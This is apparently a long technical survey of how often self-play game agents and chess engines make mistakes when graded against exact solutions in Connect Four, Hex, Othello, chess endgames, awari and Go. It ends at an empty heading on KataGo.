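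Fifty wins cannot establish the course project's conclusion that its agent plays optimally as first player and has no room left to improve. Even for the first player alone, a proof would require checking the agent's answer to every possible defence, including weak moves that a perfect opponent would never choose. In the AlphaZero.jl tests, which include a wider range of positions, agents of a similar design do make mistakes.

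Scheiermann and Konen found that a strong agent could fail badly against unfamiliar play. Their trained agent won 91 of 100 games against a near-perfect opponent. But when it moved second against a plain Monte Carlo tree search, without using search itself, it won one game, drew two and lost 97. The tree search had no training and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

The second player starts from a lost position, so losing doesn't by itself prove that the agent made a mistake. But the plain search program, playing first, lost 80 of 100 games to the near-perfect program and 97 to the trained agent with search added, so it evidently gave up its winning position most of the time. The trained agent without search must have had many chances to draw or win, and it missed nearly all of them. Scheiermann and Konen suggest that it had learned by playing against itself,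 a near-optimal player, and had never seen moves as surprising as the search program's.

In these results, a player's total number of wins is also a poor guide to how close it is to perfect play. When moving second against the plain search program, the trained agent with search won 17 more games than the near-perfect program did. This may be partly because the near-perfect program, when losing, looks for the longest defence, which is not always the one most likely to confuse a weak opponent. Across the tournament, the trained agent also won slightly more often, with 66.3 percent of games compared with 64.9 percent for the near-perfect program.

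Other AlphaZero-style agents have done far worse from the opening. Scheiermann and Konen let ConnectZero, an agent that people can play online, move first in ten games against each of their two best players. It lost eight games to the alpha-beta program and all ten to the trained agent with search. It had started each of these 18 games in a winning position, because the first player in Connect Four can force a win.

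### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are safest between results from the same experiment. Scheiermann and Konen kept the opponent and starting position the same when they added search to an agent, and its failures fell from nine games in 100 to one. The *AlphaZero* network's wins with and without search also came against the same opponent from the same starting position, although its smaller network came from a separate training run.

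Win counts from these two sources are also roughly comparable, since both agents moved first from an empty board, where the correct result is a win. However, one opponent was perfect and the other only near-perfect, and they may have chosen differently when every available move lost. This difference in opponents alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 91 percent against 42 percent for the agents without search, but the gap between 99 wins of 100 and 50 of 50 is too small to indicate a real difference between the agents.

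The 21.5 percent of failed moves from Kong and colleagues and the implied rates in the table measure different things, so comparing them does not show that one agent errs 50 or 400 times as often as another. Kong and colleagues count slower wins and faster losses as failures, and their figure covers both players in games full of mistakes. The rates in the table cover only the first player, only until the win is lost, and mostly along lines where the opponent plays well. The 41 percent failure rate on random positions also has no counterpart in the AlphaZero.jl tests, which use a different standard and group positions by difficulty.

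Researchers could remove most of these differences by grading all the agents on the same positions. Takizawa notes that tables that fully solve Connect Four are publicly available, so the value of any position is easy to look up. Researchers could, for instance, regrade the 2,165 moves from Kong and colleagues by game value alone, leaving out lost positions. For whole games, it would be most useful to also count the different positions in which the agent had to choose.

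## Do trained agents play small-board Hex and Othello perfectly?

In Hex, the best trained agents come close to perfect play from an empty board, but they still seem to lose some games they could have won. In Othello, researchers have tested trained agents against strong programs and human champions, but nobody appears to have used exact results to count the agents' mistakes.

In Hex, Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges of the board with stones, and White the left and right. Stones never move or leave the board. Black goes first and wins under perfect play, unless the players use the swap rule.

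In Othello, every new disc must trap and flip at least one enemy disc, and a player who cannot do this must pass. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Under perfect play, the second player wins on the 6×6 board and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, on the 4×4 board. The full 8×8 game is a draw.

### How Hex agents approach perfect play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to find out how the computation needed for strong play grows with the size of the game. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved a total of 2,800 copies of them during training. Copies trained for the same board size played 1,024 games against one another, half with each colour, using a tree search of 64 nodes per move.

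Jones converted the results into Elo ratings, with MoHex's rating set to zero. MoHex is a conventional Hex program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The top agents played 128 games against it, and Jones concluded that they were on par with perfect play.

Weaker agents never played MoHex, so estimates of their distance from perfect play depend on a chain of results against other agents. Such chains can mislead if, for example, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. As a check, Jones had each agent play about 64,000 games against a single top agent. The resulting ratings were noisier but followed a similar pattern.

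As training computation increases, the best ratings first stay at the level of random play, then climb steadily and level off near zero. Jones fitted the climb with a straight line:

Elo ≈ 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and n is the number of cells along one side of the board. Ten times as much computation adds about 500 points. Setting the rating to zero gives log₁₀ C = (430n + 4400)/510, so adding one row and one column multiplies the computation needed by 10^(430/510), or about seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, or about 120,000 times as much computation. Fits to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

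Even so, the fastest 9×9 agent came close to perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card. A network with two main layers of 512 neurons and about 500,000 parameters was large enough.

Jones also varied the search budget of trained 9×9 agents from 1 to 512 nodes per move. An agent with ten times as much training could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one node. At that rate, an agent that needed 512 nodes per move would need about 34 after ten times the training.

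### How close is "on par with perfect play"?

The three-hour figure is for an agent rated −50, which Jones describes as almost equal to perfect play. Such an agent would score about 43 points from 100 games against a perfect player, according to the Elo formula.

Jones left out the swap rule and had the players take each colour equally often. A perfect agent would therefore score exactly 50 against a perfect opponent, by winning every game as Black and losing every game as White. An imperfect agent cannot win as White either, so its points must all come from its games as Black. This makes it possible to convert a rating into the share of winning positions that the agent spoils:

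| Rating relative to a perfect player | Points from 100 games | Games as Black that the agent spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none |
| −27 | 46 | 8% |
| −50 | 43 | 14% |
| −100 | 36 | 28% |

An agent that takes three hours to train thus still loses about one in seven of the games it should win.

The best agents do better, but they aren't perfect. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) lists the win rates of four of Jones's 9×9 agents as Black against MoHex. Three won 92.2 percent of their games and the fourth won 77 percent. If each agent played half of its 128 games as Black, that is 59 and 49 wins out of 64.

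Black starts in a won position and Hex has no draws, so if MoHex plays perfectly, each loss by Black contains exactly one mistake. The main agent in the study lost five of 64 games and therefore made five mistakes. With so few games, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 percent. If Black needs about 25 correct moves to win, the agent made a mistake on about 0.3 percent of its moves.

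These losses are compatible with Jones's comparison, which used the overall win rate. If the agent lost every game as White, it won 59 of 128 games, or 46 percent, which is well within statistical uncertainty of 50 percent. But a perfect player would never lose to MoHex when playing Black, so a single loss as Black shows that an agent is imperfect.

The matches also cover few positions. Once Black opens correctly, White loses whatever it plays and so cannot make a mistake. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the 64 games the agent played as Black. At 25 moves per game, it made about 1,600 decisions in those games, some perhaps repeated, while even a 7×7 board has about 10^22 positions.

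Leaving out the swap rule made the test easier. An agent playing Black could open with the same strong move every time and never had to judge a doubtful opening. Researchers know which side wins with perfect play after each of the 81 first moves on the 9×9 board, so they could check an agent's swap decisions exactly. They could also start games after each possible opening and let the agent play the winning side.

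### Connections that the agents recognise

Lovering and colleagues tested whether Jones's agents could handle particular patterns of stones. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of the same colour separated by two empty cells, each of which touches both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other.

The researchers used seven patterns in which one player can force or block a connection. These included the bridge, three larger links in the middle of the board, links from a stone to an edge, and two ladder patterns, in which one player keeps pushing along an edge and the other keeps blocking. They also used two kinds of cell that players should leave alone. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, who can respond to any opposing stone placed there by making it useless.

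One set of tests examined what the network represents internally. For each pattern, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and others with the same stones scattered. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the pattern from the activity of a single layer of the network.

A probe can succeed by using accidental features of the boards, so the researchers also trained probes on scrambled boards, in which each cell always moved to the same random new place. The scrambling kept all the information but destroyed the connections between cells. If a probe did better on real boards than on scrambled ones, the network had learned something about how the pattern works in Hex.

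The researchers also tested whether the agent could use the patterns in play. They placed a pattern at a random spot on each of 100 boards and connected it to the edges. They gave the opponent a nearly finished chain, then had it attack the pattern. The agent won if it answered correctly and lost otherwise. Because of how they had built the positions, the researchers knew the correct answers without using a solver.

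By the end of training, the main agent could use all seven patterns to win. The search improved at this before the network did, about halfway through training, when it often overrode the network's top-ranked move. The raw policy then caught up, as expected, because AlphaZero trains its policy to copy the search. This may help explain why Jones could replace search with extra training.

Lovering and colleagues also distinguished short-term from long-term patterns. A short-term pattern already connects to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. A long-term pattern is useful but doesn't decide the game by itself. The probes detected both kinds, but were slightly worse at detecting long-term patterns. Short-term patterns were clearest in the network's last layers, and long-term patterns in its middle layers.

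The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Recognising a short-term pattern requires following chains across the whole board, which may take more layers of processing. Short-term patterns also directly affect the next move, so the network may represent them close to its output. The researchers tested neither explanation.

The playing tests covered only short-term patterns. They show that the agent can finish a connection under attack, but not that it knows which connections to build earlier in the game. In Connect Four, similar agents made more mistakes in long-term decisions than in short-term ones, and these tests cannot show whether the same is true in Hex. Lovering and colleagues also point out that a single rule, "interrupt the chain the opponent is about to complete", would explain success on all the patterns. But pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests the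 patterns themselves also mattered.

The agent did less well with the cells it should have left alone. In 25 percent of those tests, it played in at least one such cell while continuing the game against itself. A move in a dead cell amounts to passing, which is harmless if the player's connection is already safe but can lose the game if the player needed that turn. The 25 percent figure does not separate these cases, although an exact solver could.

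Many of the wasted moves were probably harmless. Lovering and colleagues describe a position in which Black had already secured a connection between the two edges, but the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Most available moves had value estimates above 0.98, so the search had little basis for selecting the quickest win. In another position, the search usually preferred a move that won a turn later to one that won at once. MoHex avoids these slower but still winning moves because its programmers included a rule for completing the winning connection.

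### Othello agents against programs and champions

Some researchers have tested 8×8 Othello agents against Edax, the program that Takizawa modified to solve the game. Edax is not a perfect opponent in these matches because its level setting limits how many moves ahead it searches in the middle of the game. It searches deeper near the end.

Scheiermann and Konen used the same method for Othello as for Connect Four, again adding tree search only for the test games. Training took 250,000 games and about 1.8 hours on an ordinary processor. Because the agent and Edax always play the same move in the same position, the researchers trained 20 agents with different random patterns of cells. Each agent played Edax once with each colour, which gave 40 games per level.

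Without search, the agents won fewer than half their games against Edax from level 2 upward. With 10,000 simulations per move, they beat it at every level up to 7 and won more than a quarter of their games at levels 8 and 9. Othello is a draw under perfect play, so an agent that loses from the normal opening must have made at least one mistake. The results do not show where the mistakes occurred or how many there were.

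Scheiermann and Konen traced some of the losses to forced passes. At level 8 and above, Edax sometimes left the agent without a legal move for its last two to four turns, then moved several times in a row and overturned the agent's lead. Players can fill the last seven squares in at most 5,040 orders, so 10,000 simulations could in principle cover them all. The agent therefore probably made the mistake that allowed the passes before that point.

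Adding a small search of 100 simulations per move to the self-play training games raised the agents' win rate against level 8 from 34 to 66 percent, but training took about 30 times as long.

Norelli and Panconesi (2021) based their agent, OLIVAW, more closely on the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. It learned from about 50,000 self-play games over 30 days on a free cloud service. The researchers entered four versions with different search budgets in a tournament with four levels of Edax. They started games from random eight-move openings that Edax rated nearly even, to avoid repeated games.

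OLIVAW with 10,000 nodes per move won the tournament with 56.5 points out of 70, two points ahead of Edax at level 10. Edax narrowly won their ten-game series, 5.5 to 4.5, while searching millions of positions per move. Edax only estimated the value of the openings, so these results cannot prove which player made a mistake in a given game.

OLIVAW also played anonymously on the website OthelloQuest and met two leading human players. The Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, beat an early version in a five-game series. The researchers found that OLIVAW had lost winning positions in the final moves. Until then, they had saved time by stopping many self-play games once one side's position looked hopeless, so OLIVAW had seen fewer endings. They began playing every training game to the end, and a later version won the second series 4–0. That version had also trained for longer, so the change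 may not account for all of the improvement.

Michele Borassi, a former world champion, then beat OLIVAW 2–1. With 18 squares empty in the last game, OLIVAW's value estimate was favourable, but it dropped sharply when Borassi found the only move that avoided defeat. Borassi went on to win 47–17. Since the starting position is a draw, OLIVAW must have made at least one mistake in each of its two losses. Norelli and Panconesi concluded that OLIVAW was not yet superhuman.

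### How researchers could count Othello mistakes

No published study seems to grade an AlphaZero-style Othello agent's moves one by one against exact results, on 4×4, on 6×6 or in the endings of 8×8 games. Small boards would be the natural place to count mistakes, and several groups have trained such agents for 6×6 Othello. Scheiermann and Konen mention Thakoor and colleagues, who needed three days of training on a cloud service; Wang and colleagues, who studied training settings; and Chang and colleagues, who tried several changes to AlphaZero in 2018 and judged them by playing against the original method.

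Match results on the 6×6 Othello board do reveal some mistakes. The second player wins under perfect play, so if the first player wins or draws from the normal opening, the second player must have made at least one mistake.

Takizawa's semi-strong solution would allow a much finer count. If an agent's opponent always plays the move stored in the solution, the solution covers every position the agent faces and every position it could reach with its next move. A researcher could then look up the exact score after each legal move and compare the agent's choice with the best one.

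Against a perfect opponent in 6×6 Othello, an agent can make a mistake that changes the winner only when it moves second, because the first player loses anyway. When the agent moves first, the final score still measures its mistakes. With best play, the first player loses by four discs, so an agent that loses by ten has given up six discs through inexact moves.

Games between two trained agents would often reach positions that are not stored, but a search could solve them. In 1993, Feinstein's program usually needed a day to decide who wins a 6×6 position with 29 empty squares. Takizawa measured Edax's speed on the 8×8 board at about 12 million positions per second per core for each gigahertz of processor speed. At that rate, one 3 GHz core would take about 19 minutes to examine the forty billion positions that Feinstein searched to find the exact score of the 6×6 game. Most positions later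 in the game should take much less time. A researcher with a similarly fast program for the 6×6 board could therefore grade complete games on an ordinary computer.

On the 8×8 board, the same approach works for the endgame. Norelli and Panconesi note that conventional engines typically play the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly by searching to the end of the game. They also published every move of OLIVAW's games against Di Mattei and Borassi, so anyone could use Edax to count OLIVAW's endgame mistakes.

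Earlier positions take more computation to solve. Takizawa's proof searched an average of about a billion positions for each position with 36 empty squares, which would take roughly half a minute on the same 3 GHz core. Some took far longer, and the proof needed only bounds on many of the scores. Using Edax's quick estimates instead would be risky. Takizawa suspects they have large systematic errors for positions that rarely occur in real games, and an agent that learned without human games may well reach such positions.

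## How often does Leela Chess Zero spoil a won or drawn endgame?

Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, rarely spoils a simple endgame when it searches. In 20.6 million positions from six four-piece endgames, a strong Leela network from 2021 made 47,581 mistakes without search, or one per 434 positions. With 1,600 simulations per move, it made 89 mistakes, or one per 232,000 positions, approximately. In a harder five-piece endgame, the same network erred in one in 54 positions without search and about one in 3,600 with 1,600 simulations per move.

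These counts come from Haque's thesis, which extends the paper by Haque, Wei and Müller. Leela chose one move in each decision position, and a tablebase showed whether the move was a mistake.

### Endings, networks and settings

Researchers name a chess ending by its pieces, with White's in capitals and Black's in lowercase: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight and P for pawn. KQkr, for example, is king and queen against king and rook. Either player may move first, so the KQkr test includes positions in which Leela has the rook. KPkr and KRkp are the same ending with the colours swapped.

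Haque tested three three-piece endings (KPk, KQk and KRk) and six of the fifteen four-piece endings in which each side has a king and one other piece. In all six, either side can have a won position. Haque left out endings such as KQkb, in which only one side can win, and endings with three pieces against a bare king, such as KBNk, which many human players find hard to win. The totals are therefore not an average over all four-piece endings.

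Both networks came from T60, a long self-play training run by Leela's volunteers. The run saved more than 10,000 versions of its network. The strong network was the best version up to May 2021 and was rated 3062 on the project's own self-play scale. The weak network was rated 1717 and had been updated only 60 times since its random start.

Haque ran version 0.27 of the engine with two changes to its default settings. One switched off a feature, absent from AlphaZero, that saves time by ending the exploration of unpromising moves early. The other limited the search to a single thread, which makes Leela's choices repeatable. Haque used search budgets of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations; Leela uses 800 in its training games. Even with these small budgets, searching millions of positions took a long time, and KQkq alone took 30 days.

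An engine in competition searches far more. In the forum thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020), one user reported a search of 125,000 nodes in the first second with a small network. The tests may also have put the raw policy at a disadvantage, because Leela's network normally receives the preceding positions of the game along with the current one, and an isolated test position has none.

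### Mistakes with three and four pieces

| Ending | Decision positions | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 | Weak, no search | Weak, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 0 |
| KQk | 20,743 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 109 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 | 175,623 | 4,429 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 | 141,104 | 1,547 |
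| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 177,263 | 644 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 | 474,896 | 19,066 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 | 449,807 | 18,756 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 | 643,187 | 35,549 |
| All four-piece endings | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 89 | 2,061,880 | 79,991 |

With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes without search, all in KPk, and none with 400 simulations. With four pieces, it made mistakes in 0.231 percent of positions without search and 0.0035 percent with 400 simulations. It made 249 mistakes with 800 simulations and 89 with 1,600, so each doubling of the number of simulations removed almost two-thirds of them.

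Leela's accuracy varied greatly between endings. In KRkr, 400 simulations were enough for a perfect score. KPkp made up 23 percent of the four-piece positions but accounted for 58 percent of the mistakes Leela still made with 1,600 simulations.

These rates are calculated from the thesis's counts because the paper's table of error rates for won and drawn positions contains slips. All its entries are supposed to be percentages, but those in the KPkq row make sense only as fractions. That row gives error rates without search of 0.00118 for wins and 0.00294 for draws, while 6,132 mistakes in 4.3 million positions is 0.142 percent, or 0.00142 as a fraction. The KPkr row mixes fractions and percentages. Read as percentages, its entries put Leela's error rate in won positions at 0.202 percent without search and 0.411 percent with 400 simulations, although total mistakes in that ending fell from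 13,227 to 196. The thesis repeats the problem because it prints the same figures as logarithms.

### What happens with a fifth piece

For the five-piece test, Haque took a random 1 percent of KQRkq, which left 830,716 decision positions.

| Pieces | No search | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three (KPk, KQk, KRk) | 0.009% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four (six endings) | 0.231% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
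| Five (KQRkq only) | 1.857% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

With 400 simulations, Leela made about 710 mistakes in the KQRkq sample, nearly as many as in all six four-piece endings together, which have 25 times as many positions. With 1,600 simulations it still made about 230, which suggests it would choose a wrong move in roughly 23,000 of the ending's 121.8 million legal positions. The sample is large enough to keep sampling error small, and the true error rate for the whole ending probably lies between 0.024 and 0.031 percent.

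Search also helped less with five pieces than with four. Going from no search to 1,600 simulations divided the number of mistakes by 535 in the four-piece endings but only by 67 in KQRkq, the five-piece ending. The error rate in KQRkq was 8 times the four-piece rate without search and 64 times with 1,600 simulations.

The extra piece may not account for the whole increase. KQRkq is the only five-piece ending in the thesis, and Haque chose it partly because some of its wins are very long, up to 131 single moves. The closest comparison is with KQkq, which lacks only the rook. Without search, the error rate was 0.15 percent in KQkq and 1.86 percent in KQRkq. With 1,600 simulations, Leela made 6 mistakes in two million KQkq positions and about 230 in less than one million KQRkq positions. Other five-piece endings could have quite different error rates.

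### How much a better network helps

Without search, the weak network erred in 10 percent of the four-piece positions, 43 times as often as the strong one. In a later talk, Haque and colleagues described the improvement as 20 to 80 times. Five of the endings fall in that range, but in rook against rook (KRkr) the weak network made 703 times as many mistakes as the strong one.

Search widened the gap between the weak and strong networks, because a better network makes every simulation more useful. With 1,600 simulations per move, the weak network made almost 900 times as many mistakes as the strong one. It also made more mistakes than the strong network made without search (79,991 against 47,581), although the weak network with search did better in KQkr and KPkp.

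Haque concludes that the networks approach perfect play as they train. The error rate clearly fell between the two snapshots, but two are too few to tell whether it would eventually reach zero or level off above it. The networks also differed in more than training. The strong one had 30 blocks of layers instead of 24 and two extra outputs, including the "moves left head".

### Leela and Stockfish on the same positions

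Sadmine and colleagues ran a similar test on Leela 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1, the leading conventional engine. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and a small, fast neural network that scores positions. The test covered 18.4 million positions from 17 endings, including a 1 percent sample of six five-piece endings in which White has a king and two other pieces and Black has a king and a pawn.

Adding up the mistakes that the paper lists for the two engines without search gives these rates:

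| Pieces | Positions | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 151,772 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Four | 9,948,236 | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Five | 8,275,235 | 1.63% | 1.70% |
| All | 18,375,243 | 1.54% | 1.24% |

Leela made mistakes less often than Stockfish with four pieces and at nearly the same rate with five. But KBNkp heavily affects the five-piece average, because it produced 62 percent of Stockfish's five-piece mistakes. Without that ending, Stockfish's rate falls to 0.78 percent and Leela's to 1.28 percent. The overall ranking therefore depends on which endings the researchers included.

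The separate endings also show that an extra piece doesn't always make a position harder:

| Ending | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| KQkp | 0.60% | 0.84% |
| KQNkp | 0.54% | 0.99% |
| KQBkp | 0.34% | 1.04% |
| KQRkp | 0.27% | 1.21% |
| KRkp | 3.70% | 1.69% |
| KRNkp | 1.55% | 1.86% |
| KRBkp | 1.01% | 1.27% |
| KBNkp | 5.14% | 3.41% |

When White has a queen and gets another piece, Leela errs slightly more often and Stockfish less often. When White has a rook, adding a bishop helps both engines, and adding a knight helps only Stockfish. None of these changes is nearly as large as the twelvefold rise from KQkq to KQRkq in Haque's data. The defender in KQRkq also has a queen, which can keep giving check or set up a capture, while a lone pawn can do much less against an extra piece.

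Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search 400 nodes in four sets of positions: drawn KQkr, won KRkr, drawn KRkp and won KRkp. Both engines made far fewer mistakes than they had without search, and Leela still did better than Stockfish in all four sets. However, the researchers had picked these sets because the engines' results without search differed significantly, and Leela had done better in each of them. They did not repeat the test in the five-piece endings where Stockfish had done better.

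A limit of 400 nodes also handicaps Stockfish much more than Leela, because Stockfish is designed to examine huge numbers of positions quickly. In an experiment described in the thread that 123 started, one user gave Leela 1,000 nodes per move and Stockfish a million.

### Problems with the comparison

Sadmine and colleagues describe both engines as playing their raw policy, but Stockfish has no policy, because its network only scores positions. Choosing a move with that network requires either scoring the position after each legal move or running a very short search, and they do not explain which method they used.

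If Stockfish scored the position after each move, a fair comparison would have Leela do the same with its value estimate. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela was rated 2418 when it moved to the position with the best value estimate, compared with 2292 when it used the raw policy. It also solved 95.9 percent of the puzzles instead of 88.6 percent.

The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting allowed at the time. This setting weakens Stockfish, which is much stronger without it. According to Haque's thesis, Stockfish chooses weaker moves with a certain probability at its lower skill levels. If the rating limit works the same way, it caused some of the mistakes in the test.

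It is also unclear which Leela took part. The paper does not name the network or explain how Leela was held to 2850. Six of the endings also appear in Haque's thesis, so their error rates without search can be compared:

| Ending | Haque, strong network | Sadmine and colleagues | Haque, weak network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.15% | 0.96% | 8.5% |
| KQkr | 0.25% | 0.99% | 8.9% |
| KRkr | 0.01% | 0.34% | 7.3% |
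| KPkp | 0.44% | 1.66% | 10.0% |
| KPkq (KQkp) | 0.14% | 0.84% | 10.4% |
| KPkr (KRkp) | 0.24% | 1.69% | 11.7% |

Leela in the newer test erred about four to 33 times as often as Haque's strong network. The true gap may be wider, because Sadmine and colleagues also counted drawn positions in which no move loses, which lowers their error rate.

Its results with king and queen against a bare king (KQk) are stranger still. It spoiled 173 of 18,081 wins, or 0.96 percent. Haque's strong network made no mistakes in this ending, and even the weak one erred in only 0.53 percent of its positions. A network that plays KQkq nearly nine times as accurately as the weak one should not do worse in this simpler ending. A setting designed to make Leela choose inferior moves could explain the result, as could an error in the test.

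The numbers of positions don't match either. Sadmine and colleagues set out to cover every won or drawn position in the four-piece endings, and they tested 569,812 positions in KPkp. Haque's KPkp set should be smaller, because it excludes positions in which a mistake was impossible, but it has 4,733,080.

For these reasons, Haque's counts are the better guide to how accurately Leela plays simple endings. The comparison with Stockfish shows that both engines make mistakes without search and far fewer with a little search, but it doesn't show which engine plays endings better. In a small test posted in the forum thread, Stockfish 11 solved 97 of 100 difficult endgame problems and Leela solved 64. Other users objected that the Leela network was more than a year old.

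### Newer networks and language models

The evidence on Leela is several years old. The strong network Haque tested dates from May 2021, and Sadmine and colleagues published their results in 2023. Leela's developers have since moved to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and nobody appears to have repeated the tablebase tests on them.

Leela's newer transformer networks should make fewer mistakes in endgames than its older convolutional ones. In a convolutional network, each square exchanges information only with its neighbours at each step. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information about a piece in one corner of the board therefore needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. In a transformer, any square can use information from any other in a single step, which should help with queens and rooks on an open board. Without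 search, the project's strongest transformer was nearly 300 Elo points better than its strongest convolutional network.

That rating gain comes from whole games, most of which are decided with many pieces on the board, so it cannot be converted into an endgame error rate. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) also tested their networks on games and puzzles. Their largest network solved 93.5 percent of the puzzles without search. They also describe a computer tournament position in which Leela, using a similar network, held a draw by building a fortress, a defensive set-up the stronger side cannot break through. Their large network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent, while Stockfish evaluated the position as clearly lost for Leela after searching 11 billion nodes. The example is impressive, but the researchers chose it to illustrate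 the network's strengths.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has the same gap. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the inner workings of a Leela transformer, which solved 88.6 percent of a set of puzzles without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) trained chess networks to play better without search and rated them by games against one another. Puzzles have known solutions, but most require finding a forced win, often by a sacrifice. A tablebase test also includes quiet positions and draws that a player must defend.

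Language models have had even less testing of this kind. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) had each model play 32 games against engines of different strengths, and used Stockfish with a million nodes to check the models' explanations. A single game with one of the leading models often cost more than $15, which limited the testing. Testing such a model on 20 million positions would be unaffordable, but a random sample of a thousand would be enough to measure an error rate of a few percent.

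*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checked neural networks against every position of two chess endings, but these networks had not learned by self-play. Language models wrote their weights directly. A network based on general rules of play could force mate from only 8.66 percent of the 175,168 positions with king and rook against king, and 29.16 percent of the 144,508 with king and queen against king. A second version, which contained the distance to mate for each position, forced mate from all of them, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen.

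This standard is stricter than Haque's, because a player can keep a won position forever without giving checkmate. Haque's result for KRk and KQk therefore shows that Leela always keeps the win, but not that it always gives checkmate.

### When Leela can look up the answer

Engines in competition may consult tablebases, so these error rates may not fully apply to a tournament version of Leela. Haque's Leela evidently played without tablebases, since a complete set would have prevented its mistakes.

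Early support for the tables caused new problems. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), version 0.17 could look up whether a position was won, but not how far away the win was. It could do this only directly after a capture or pawn move. With seven pieces on the board and a 99 percent chance of winning, Leela might give away a piece to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as a certain win. It then had to find the win by itself, and sometimes failed.

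The tables add little to Leela's overall strength. A user in the 2020 forum thread estimated the gain at about 10 Elo points, or 1.4 extra points in 100 games, because the endings that Leela plays badly seldom occur. The estimate is informal, but it fits Haque's finding that even a small search removes most mistakes in positions with few pieces.

Tablebases can also influence a network during training. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) describes a training run in which volunteers' computers played the self-play games as usual, and the project's server then checked them against tablebases. When a game reached a position in the tables, the server replaced the game's result with the tablebase result for all earlier positions. Leela Chess Zero's *whats going on with training* (2019) reports that a network that won a major computer championship had extra training with seven-piece tables.

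Neither Haque's thesis nor the paper states whether the T60 run used such corrections. If it did, the strong network learned partly from exact results, and an agent trained by self-play alone might make more mistakes than the 47,581 Haque counted.

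## What do exact solutions show in Go endgames, awari, Nim and Chomp?

Exact solutions have revealed many wrong moves by programs that people thought were almost perfect. An early case is awari, an African board game that researchers solved in 2002. Its two leading programs had chosen the best move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

The accuracy of self-play agents varies just as much from game to game. In late Go positions, KataGo usually keeps its win. In Nim, a children's game with a simple winning rule, an agent trained on seven heaps of counters found winning moves hardly more often than a random player.

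### Awari programs before and after the solution

Awari uses two rows of six pits, one row for each player, with four stones in each pit at the start. A player takes all the stones from one of their own pits and drops them one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone lands in one of the opponent's pits and brings it to two or three stones, the player captures them. A player needs more than 24 of the 48 stones to win.

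In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) worked backwards from finished games to find the result of all 889 billion positions. The computation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that perfect play from the opening ends in a draw.

They then checked eight games that the programs Marvin and Softwari had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Both programs looked up positions with 34 or fewer stones in complete tables, so the games stopped there. Before that point, Marvin chose the right move 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent. Some of the wrong moves came from the programs' opening books.

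Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone, so these figures include inexact moves that didn't change the game value (win, draw or loss). According to the exact scores printed with the games, only about 30 of the roughly 60 wrong moves changed it. Each program made about 15 of these mistakes in roughly 195 moves, or 8 percent, so Softwari's higher percentage of correct moves comes entirely from making fewer inexact moves.

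The match results hid most of the errors. Five of the eight games ended in a draw, the correct result, but in three of them both programs made mistakes that cancelled out. In the last game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to their database by about 27 stones to 21.

### How a solver adds up a Go position

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Nobody can solve the full game, but late positions are easier to solve because most of the board is settled. The areas still in dispute are often separated by stones that neither player can capture, so a move in one area doesn't affect the others.

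A solver can therefore examine each area separately. If five areas can each reach 20 positions, the whole board has 20^5, or 3.2 million, combinations, but the solver only has to examine 100 positions.

A Go endgame solver can't just add up the best score in each area, because the players may switch areas after every move. If one player answers elsewhere, the other can move twice in a row in the same area. The solver instead calculates a combinatorial game value for each area, which accounts for what either player could gain by moving there.

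The solver uses these values to calculate each move's *incentive*, the amount by which the move improves the player's position. A move whose incentive is at least as good as all the others is the best move on the whole board. When some incentives can't be ranked against each other, the solver runs an ordinary search on only the moves that remain. This method can solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out.

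### KataGo's mistakes in Go endgames

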